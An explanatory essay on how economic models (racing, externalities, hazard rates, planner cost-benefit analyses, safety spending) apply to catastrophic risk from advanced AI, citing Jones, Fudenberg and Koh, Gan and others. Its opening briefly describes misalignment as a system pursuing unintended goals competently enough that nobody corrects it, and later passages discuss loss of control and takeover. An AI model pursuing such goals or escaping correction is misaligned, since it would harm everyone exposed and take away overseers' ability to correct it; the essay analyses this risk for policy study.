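# How incentive, externality and bargaining models apply to the risks of advanced AI

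## The economic ideas and the risk they are applied to

A few companies, and possibly some state projects, are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. Many researchers, including some who build these systems, think it could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a system to design a pathogen. It could also happen through misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, competently enough that nobody corrects it in time. Either way, the harm would reach both the builders and people who had no part in building the system.

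Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers use mathematical models to study how developers (the companies and states that build the most capable systems) decide how fast to go and how much care to take. Most of these tools were first made to study pollution, patents and wars. The newer puzzle is why some of the people who lead AI development continue with it while saying publicly that it could end in disaster and that they would like it to go more slowly.

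### Warning and building at the same time

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open their game-theory paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask exactly why coordination is hard.

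By September Amodei was calling for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In October his company filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such a filing is weak evidence of what executives believe, because companies routinely list every conceivable risk. Still, 93 pages out of 335 is a lot. SpaceX used 38 out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similarly mixed position on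 30 November. He asked in a statement on X for limits on how smart "superintelligence" may become relative to people, but in the accompanying blog post he called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

A philosophy teacher writes in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that many students, once they understand the argument about existential risk, ask why anyone is still building advanced AI. The usual reply is that if we don't, someone else will. That may be right, but it combines several independent assumptions about how much a developer loses when a rival builds it first, how much of the harm from a catastrophe falls on the developer itself, and whether the rival would stop if it saw others stopping. Anyone modeling this reply has to specify each assumption separately.

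A less charitable reading is that the warnings serve the companies. Critics of government intervention argue that it would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist and co-author of one of the models, offers a third reading in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean. A firm may want industry-wide rules because a rule that binds everyone relieves it of the pressure to cut safety in order to keep up. Either motive would lead a firm to ask for regulation, so no one can tell from the request alone whether it wants protection from competitors or relief from a dangerous race.

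### The vocabulary

An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. A courier paid per parcel has a stronger incentive to drive fast than one paid by the hour, whatever either thinks about road safety. Modellers likewise look at what AI developers gain from each choice and leave aside what they say they believe.

Economists call the harm that a choice does to other people an externality. For example, a household that heats with damp wood fills a shared courtyard with smoke. It breathes some of the smoke itself, but the neighbours breathe most of it, so the household burns more than it would if it had to breathe it all. In the textbook example, a factory pollutes a river and all the harm falls on people downstream. AI risk is more like the courtyard, because developers are exposed to it too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic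 Risk* (2025) models a risk that hits every competitor equally. A developer therefore has some selfish reason for caution, but it may not be enough.

A public good, such as a flood wall, benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. Each homeowner behind the wall would like the others to pay, so the wall ends up too low. Similarly, if one AI developer slows down and the world becomes safer, its rivals benefit without slowing down themselves.

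An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. When the front rows at a concert stand up, the rows behind have to stand too. Everyone would see just as well if everyone sat, and their feet would hurt less, but a person who sits down alone sees only backs. So an equilibrium can be bad for all concerned. Some situations also have more than one: a country can settle on driving on the left or on the right, and either will hold once people expect it. To judge how bad an equilibrium is, economists compare it with what a social planner would choose, an imagined single decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. (Some papers on AI use a narrower benchmark. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with the speed that would be best for the competing companies jointly, which leaves customers and everyone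 else out of the sum.)

In a contest, the prize goes mainly to whoever finishes first. Suppose two buyers want the same flat and the seller will take the first firm offer. A structural survey takes a week, so each buyer has a reason to skip it. That reason gets stronger the more they want the flat and the more they suspect the other buyer has already skipped the survey. If the floor later gives way, only the winner bears the harm, whereas in models of AI competition the harm can also fall on others.

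The last of these ideas is the commitment problem, in which an agreement that would benefit both sides fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. For example, a homeowner would gladly pay a builder in advance for a lower price, and the builder would gladly accept. But once he has the money, the builder does better by starting another job. Both of them know this, so they make no deal. Homeowners and builders usually solve this problem with a contract that a court can enforce. Rival states have no court above them with the power to enforce a bargain, and Amodei's remark about enforceable agreements suggests that companies see a similar gap.

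### From a hazard rate to a probability

Most of the models describe danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The same measure applies to house fires. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*, a May 2026 lecture, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. Over a thirty-year mortgage, the chance of a fire is about 9.5 percent. Adding the thirty annual chances gives 10 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts some burned houses more than once.

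Gan works through a case closer to the subject, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. That leaves a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. In continuous time, which the papers prefer, one adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard $H$ (here 0.12) and converts it:

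$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

$P$ and $H$ are nearly equal when both are small, but $P$ falls further below $H$ as $H$ grows. The same hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 45 percent after five years and 70 percent after ten. The formula also works when the hazard changes over time. In Gan's main scenario, developers at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe during that time. Solving the formula for $H$ gives a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. But Gan places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest.

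Discounting means giving a gain less weight the later it comes. Someone who is indifferent between \$100 now and \$105 in a year discounts at 5 percent. This is ordinary for money but gives strange answers when applied to lives. Leigh points out that at 5 percent a year, one person alive today outweighs eight billion people five hundred years from now.

Hazard and discounting act on a developer's calculation in the same way, since a profit counts for less if it is far off and also if the company may not be there to collect it. With a steady profit $\pi$ per year, a discount rate $r$ and a constant hazard $\lambda$ that would end all future profit, the value of the business is

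$$V = \int_0^\infty \pi\, e^{-(r+\lambda)t}\,dt = \frac{\pi}{r+\lambda}$$

A business that earns \$100 a year is worth \$2,000 at a discount rate of 5 percent. If it also faces a hazard of 5 percent a year that a catastrophe will destroy it, its value falls to \$1,000. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the same hazard lowers its value only from \$500 to \$400. An impatient owner has less to lose from the catastrophe because they already place little value on most of the future earnings it would destroy. This is one reason why a danger can look enormous to the public but moderate to a company's owners.

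### Where the models come from

The economics of externalities goes back to Arthur Pigou's 1920 work, and the theory of public goods developed alongside it. The contest models applied to AI come from the study of patent races. From 1979, Glenn Loury, followed by Partha Dasgupta, Joseph Stiglitz and others, studied how market structure affects how fast firms do research. In models from 1983 onwards, firms could observe each other's progress, and a firm could leap ahead of its rival or give up. The loser of a patent race has wasted some money, but society gets the invention, perhaps sooner than it needed it. None of these early models included a disaster that would affect all the racers.

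Writing about conflict in 1960, Thomas Schelling observed that rivals can hold back when both want to avoid the same bad outcome. Political scientists later tried to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have, and commitment problems are one of their better explanations.

AI safety researchers were the first to combine such ideas and apply them to AI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated "Racing to the Precipice", a model in which teams trade safety for speed, in 2013 and published it in 2016. Mainstream economists came to the subject late. Leigh said in his lecture that they had largely neglected extinction because they were used to recessions, floods and wars, after which recovery is possible. That is changing quickly. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote one of the patent-race papers of 1983, published two papers with Andrew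 Koh on AI and disaster in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Gan's followed in November. These papers are so new that critics have had little time to respond.

### What a model can and cannot establish

A model can show that seemingly contradictory behaviour has a consistent explanation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies conditions under which firms race towards something they expect to be bad, without being stupid or lying. Above a critical number of firms, each firm in the model keeps racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the Harris article that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. The model does not show that real companies are in this position, only that their behaviour is consistent with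 it.

Models can also show which assumption a result depends on, and the effect of a pause is an example. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it stops when the firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) the danger depends on how far capability has run ahead of safety, so a pause leaves everyone exposed until safety catches up. Gan allows both kinds of danger and finds a special case in which going slower raises the risk. If the danger per month before any safety research is the same at every level of capability, and training a stronger system adds none, then going slower only means more months of exposure before the dangerous period ends. (Gan assumes that it does end, for example because the finished system helps to align its successors.) People who disagree about pauses may be disagreeing about how the danger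 arises.

The models cover motives in less detail. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms that cared at all about the wider loss would find it easier to hold back. One could also add motives that make holding back harder, such as Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases, or the fear that an authoritarian state will develop advanced AI first.

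No model of this kind can supply the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can price house fires because they have long records of them, but there is no such record for human extinction. Leigh describes this problem as Knightian uncertainty, a term named after the economist Frank Knight for situations in which nobody can state the probabilities as an actuary would. Gan's 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the risk.

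Expert opinion does not settle the question either. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, described the median as roughly a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all". That slightly overstates the result, since the questions also covered disempowerment. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the risk at roughly even odds if people build AI as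 fast and as easily as they can.

Christiano's figure depends on how people build AI. Amodei argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the choices of builders and governments change the chance of disaster, so AI is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. The models partly reflect this. In Gan's, the probability depends on how fast the developers go. But the modeler still has to assume how much danger goes with each speed, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a low hazard leaves racing as an equilibrium and rules out lasting restraint between evenly matched firms that start level with safety. A high hazard rules out the strategy of always racing, and at hazards in between, either racing or restraint can happen.

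Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, but no strength of contest produces that result when the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 percent. The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are both below that threshold. The comparison is loose because the medians are for a broader question than the one in Gan's scenario, but a reader who holds the median researcher's view still has reason to be cautious about using Gan's numbers.

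## How much risk a single decision-maker should accept

Whether a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe is too high depends on the benefits of taking it and the alternatives. Economists usually begin with a social planner who decides for everyone and has no rivals. If this planner would build dangerous AI, competition is not the only reason to build it. If the planner would refuse, the developers' behaviour needs another explanation, such as competition or the fact that other people would bear most of the harm.

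### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the simplest version, which a journal published in 2024. A society can run an advanced AI for as many years $T$ as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate $g$ and carries a hazard $\delta$ that everyone dies. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume at the new level for ever. The planner chooses $T$ to maximise

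$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

where $N$ is the population, $\rho$ the discount rate, $c_0$ today's consumption and $u(c)$ the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year at consumption $c$. Being dead has a utility of zero. The first factor is the chance of survival and the rest is the value of the world that survives. Since $N$ and $\rho$ multiply everything, they have no effect on the best choice of $T$.

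One more year of use costs a fraction $\delta$ of the utility at stake, which is $\delta u(c)$ per person. It brings extra consumption $gc$, worth $gc\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens at

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people accept or pay for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. If 10,000 people would each pay \$1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay \$10 million to save one life on average. This doesn't mean any of them would agree to die for \$10 million. The US government generally uses about this figure when it sets safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), who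 interviewed Jones. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, \$10 million comes to \$250,000 a year. The average American consumes about \$40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

An AI that delivers 10 percent growth is therefore worth starting only if the hazard is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones finds that the planner never turns the AI on if the hazard is 2 percent a year, but at 1 percent turns it on and runs it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

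Economists describe this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At $\gamma=2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches an upper limit. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life is $6+\ln c$ at $\gamma=1$ and $7c-1$ at $\gamma=2$. At $\gamma=1$, this value reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. At $\gamma=2$, it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. At $\gamma=3$, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent risk.

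Jones calls the two hazards "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. At $\gamma=1$, the decision-maker accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if the hazard is 1 percent a year, but none if it is 2 percent. The calculation also uses the average American, and many people would choose differently. At $\gamma=2$, someone with half the average American's consumption would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would turn the AI on at any hazard below 4 percent a year. Someone with twice the average consumption would turn it on only if the hazard were below 0.8 percent a year.

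### Longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time chance that everyone dies when society adopts the AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever instead of 2 percent. He also tries an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He then repeats both cases assuming that AI also halves the death rate from other causes to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

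| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When utility has a ceiling, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth. Longer lives matter far more, because the planner can trade a lower risk of ordinary death directly against a higher risk of extinction. A short calculation reproduces most of this effect. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and mortality adds another 1 percent without AI or 0.5 percent with it. A steady stream of one unit a year is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 without AI and 1/0.015 = 66.7 with it. So even with no gain in consumption, the planner would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction in return for the lower death rate.

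A planner with $\gamma=2$ would therefore reject a risk of 5 or 10 percent, the survey medians, if AI brought only 10 percent growth, and would accept either risk if AI also halved mortality. But this planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever, and without AI the death rate stays at 1 percent forever.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar comparison and get far lower limits on acceptable risk. They consider transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, the economy grows at 1.75 percent a year without it and could grow at 30 percent with it, but everyone dies immediately if the AI is misaligned. At a discount rate of 3 percent and $\gamma=1.5$, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. (Their text gives 0.0028 percent, but their table gives a probability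 of 0.0028.) The limit is about 0.001 percent at $\gamma=2$ and 45 percent at $\gamma=1$.

The curvature of utility only partly explains why the acceptable risk is so low. Growiec and Prettner's results are consistent with today's consumption being about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At $\gamma=1.5$, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People in Growiec and Prettner's model are already so close to the upper limit of utility that more consumption would add almost nothing. Using Jones's value of six in the same formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Jones bases his figure on the risks people accept for money, so it is more likely to describe what people want, although nobody has observed them accepting a risk to the whole species.

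Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after years of rapid growth. With the same growth, discount rate and $\gamma$, the planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. A more patient planner would require a longer delay, since the years lost to extinction count for more. When the risk is of extinction at the start, the effect of patience depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, a more patient planner accepts a higher risk because the long, prosperous future after a successful gamble counts for more. At $\gamma=1.5$, with 30 percent growth, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent as the discount rate drops from 3 to 0.2 percent. This is because ordinary growth would also bring people close to the ceiling on utility eventually, and a patient planner is willing to wait.

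In practice, a few political leaders and chief executives would probably make the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually tolerant of existential risk. If these leaders have a $\gamma$ of 0.7, their utility has no upper bound, and across much of the range the paper considers they would build the AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

### Paying to reduce the risk

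*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth paying to make it safer. If a life is worth \$10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth \$100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US output per head (about \$85,000). Spread over two decades, it is \$5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of output, which Jones rounds to 5. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of output facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he adds that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount.

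The sum gives the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may not do that. In Jones's baseline the risk is 1 percent, and it arrives after ten years. No amount of money can remove half of it, and a sum equal to one full year's output removes half of the rest. If total spending comes to $X$ years of output, the remaining risk in percent is

$$0.5+0.5\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{X}$$

Jones calculates that the planner should spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which brings the risk down to 0.67 percent. The result depends heavily on how effective spending is assumed to be. If spending a year's output removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, the best level is 7.2 percent. If spending can reduce only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9 percent. If spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or the initial risk is only 0.1 percent, the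 planner spends nothing, because even the first dollar buys safety worth less than a dollar.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. Average spending was 8.1 percent of output. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 percent in about two thirds. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure how likely spending is to be worthwhile. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, average spending rose to 20.7 percent.

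The larger figures are hard to reconcile with the basic calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about \$134,000 a person, but the resulting cut in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about \$33,000 at \$10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the equation counts the effect of ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption that people give up to pay for it. If it counted all ten years of lost consumption, the baseline planner would spend nothing. An initial risk of 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians, would still justify spending about 8 percent of output a year. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high.

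Jones told Gilson that the US should spend at least 1 percent of its output on reducing AI risk, which is more than \$310 billion a year, or about \$860 per person. If we value a life at \$10 million, this is worth the cost when each year's spending lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. That looks achievable if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk.

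None of this requires any concern for future generations, which Shulman and Thornley treat as an advantage in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*. Longtermists hold that the huge number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent version of this argument would require reducing existential risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on it, and that they don't need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Even a little concern for the future makes a large difference, though. When Jones counts one future generation the size of the present population, his baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

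### Waiting to learn

A planner could also adopt AI slowly and see what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As long as nothing goes wrong, the planner becomes more confident that nothing will. If $\mu$ is the planner's probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive if it were, Bayes' rule gives

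$$\dot{\mu}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In the example, the probability $\mu$ that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ has dropped to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. The planner begins with the sectors where misuse would do least harm and adds others as time passes without a disaster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8 percent.

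In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the potential damages are large. Harm grows with capability, so faster improvement means more damage in the sectors that cannot switch back. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

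Schools that have not adopted the new technology are safe from the harm it does in schools, which is why holding some sectors back is valuable. They would not be safe from an AI system that killed everyone, so applying this argument to extinction takes some care. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that their method of subtracting damages from output may not suit existential risk. They also assume that the planner learns about the dangers equally fast however few sectors use the technology. If people discover the dangers mainly by using it, some early adoption is worth having as an experiment.

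### Whether standing still is safe

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, includes no risk of extinction in the world without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that this makes stagnation look perfectly safe. If some dangerous technology already exists, a society that stagnates remains exposed to it, as it would to nuclear weapons during a pause in AI.

Their argument relies on a distinction that Goff (2025) summarises. A state risk applies for every unit of time that a society spends at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new, and it disappears once the technology is established. Suppose that there is only state risk and that the hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. The cumulative hazard is then

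$$\int\delta(A_t)\,dt=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress. If a society goes through every level twice as fast, it spends half as long at each and halves its cumulative hazard. The danger in any one year may still go up in the short run, because the society reaches dangerous levels sooner. An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), gives a further reason to hurry, which is that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. Risk may first rise with wealth and then fall, and faster growth brings the fall forward.

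A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, about Aschenbrenner's earlier model, doubted this. The commenter argued that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard should fall to nearly zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That would be right if most of the danger were transition risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner include later in their analysis. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they say that running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves their cumulative risk unchanged, but that going faster adds risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Permanent stagnation would avoid the advanced experiments altogether. The growth rate that minimizes total risk may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

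AI probably poses both kinds of risk. The danger that a developer loses control of a new system is largely a transition risk, while the danger that somebody uses widely available AI to design a pathogen lasts as long as people have access and defences are weak. The 2024 result also concerns progress that speeds up in every sector at once. A developer who speeds up AI alone brings the danger forward but may not bring the defences forward unless the AI itself helps to build them.

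### Those who would die waiting

If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. Jones's models give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If the death rate is 1 percent a year and AI would halve it, each year of delay adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of dying for everyone alive, or about 5 points over ten years. For people who care only about their own survival, a ten-year pause is then worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 5 points, for example from 10 to 4 percent.

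This break-even point is very approximate. Lost growth and any state risk from other technologies make waiting less attractive. On the other hand, Jones assumes the same death rate at every age. Most of those who died during a pause would be old, and halving their death rate would give them fewer extra years than extinction would take from a child.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects mortality. When he lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with $\gamma=2$, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would also live longer. But those generations lose the longer lives only if AI never comes. In a simpler example of Jones's, with a fixed number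 of births each year, almost all of them would still benefit if society waited ten years and then used a safer version. A planner who gives them much weight should therefore be willing to wait for even a small reduction in risk.

Jones says that it may be best to delay AI until no further reduction in risk is possible, but he leaves that option out of his model. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code behind his results on pauses had made it settle on choices that were only locally optimal. In the corrected results, some planners should pause before going ahead.

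## Why developers do not bear the full cost of catastrophe

The planner in Jones's models counts everyone's gains and everyone's deaths, whereas a developer mostly counts its own. The people who cause many of AI's harms mostly escape them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of an Ohio utility that told households to expect a \$27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. It also lists catastrophic risk among AI's externalities. But extinction would also reach the people who caused it, like the smoke in the courtyard, so the question is what share of the cost they bear.

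### The developer's share

Suppose that a developer can take a step, such as training a larger model, that raises the chance of extinction by $\Delta p$. The developer gains $G$ from the step and everyone else gains $B$. In a catastrophe, the developer loses $L_d$ and everyone else loses $L_o$. A developer that considers only itself goes ahead if

$$G > \Delta p\,L_d$$

while a social planner would go ahead only if

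$$G + B > \Delta p\,(L_d + L_o)$$

The externality is everything that the developer leaves out, $B-\Delta p\,L_o$.

In an invented example, a company worth \$1 trillion takes a step that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction, so its expected loss is \$1 billion. If we value the lives of 8 billion people at \$1 million each, their expected loss is \$8 trillion. The \$1 million figure is a tenth of the US value of a statistical life, as a rough allowance for lower incomes elsewhere. The company bears about one eight-thousandth of the loss. If the step earned it \$2 billion, it would go ahead even if nobody else gained anything.

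This calculation includes the company's market value but not the value of its shareholders' lives. If 10 million people, mostly in rich countries, own the shares and value their lives at \$10 million each, their expected loss from dying is \$100 billion, a hundred times the expected loss on their shares. A board acting in its shareholders' overall interest would therefore refuse many steps that raise the share price. But boards usually base their decisions on the share price, and a small shareholder who objects can do little except sell.

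Chief executives have more control than workers over whether a company builds dangerous AI. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist who has written a free-market textbook argues that a worker who refuses to help build it achieves little, because the company will hire someone else. A commenter replies that this doesn't excuse the chief executive, who decides where the money goes, and asks why he keeps building the technology if he values his survival and thinks it is deadly.

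Jones's first model makes this more puzzling. At $\gamma=2$, the average American would accept a hazard of 1.7 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth, but someone who consumes a thousand times as much would accept only about 0.0014 percent. If founders cared only about their own consumption, they should be more cautious than the public. They may think the risk is tiny, or they may want something from AI that other people would not get, such as power, fame or a say in how the technology turns out.

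Katja Grace gives an example of the second kind in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest model yet and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. On a simple expected-value calculation, they should stop only if they value humanity's future at more than a hundred times that damage. Grace argues that a person can care a lot about humanity and still not care that much. The case for stopping is weaker if others are likely to take the same risk anyway, because a 90 percent chance that a rival would do so means that stopping removes only a tenth of the risk.

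### Why protection is undersupplied

In his University of Tasmania lecture, Leigh describes the same gap in prevention, where society gains more from an extra unit of protection than the person who pays for it does. In his model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability $A$ and falls with defensive capacity $D$, so protection can mean restraining $A$ or building up $D$. He lists five reasons why people do too little of either.

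One reason is that future people cannot bargain. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery, which can compensate its neighbours with money or free bread. Ronald Coase showed that private bargaining of this kind can deal with an externality when the parties know their rights and can negotiate cheaply. Bargaining becomes impractical if the bakery pollutes a whole city. People who are not yet born cannot negotiate, vote, sue or buy insurance. How much this matters depends on one's ethical view. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. Readers who hold the person-affecting view can reject this reason and still accept the others.

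Leigh also calls survival a global public good. Safer laboratories or better AI safeguards in one country protect every other country too, so each government has a reason to let others pay for them. This argument is stronger for small countries than for large ones. At \$10 million a life, avoiding a 0.1 percent risk to about 340 million Americans is worth \$3.4 trillion. The US government therefore has 3,400 times as much at stake as the company in the illustration, even if it counts only American lives. If it still spends little, free-riding is probably not the main explanation. Politics, which Leigh also lists, may explain more. He points out that voters see nothing when prevention succeeds, and that a single voter has little reason to study a risk they can hardly influence.

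Another reason is that developers earn more from capability than from defence. They can sell a more capable model, whereas much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and future generations. The economy therefore tends to produce dangerous inventions before the protections against them. Leigh does not measure either return, and there are exceptions, such as banks, which spend heavily on computer security because criminals constantly attack them.

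The remaining reason is uncertainty. Leigh thinks policymakers may underestimate the risk because there is so little evidence about it. They may instead overestimate it for the same reason. But ignorance is a separate problem from an externality. A developer that bore the whole cost of a catastrophe could still cause one it had not foreseen, and better research would help prevent that more than a tax would.

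### The safety that customers pay for

Markets do reward some kinds of safety. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, the agency may lose business or pay a fine, so it will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over its access fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output, before the fee, is

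$$c=a+\frac{b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the provider's training (including the safety that the model starts with) and $k$ is the firm's. The cost with a perfectly trained model is $a$, and $b$ sets the size of the extra cost that more training can reduce. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly training reduces it, and $\rho$, which is between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's own work.

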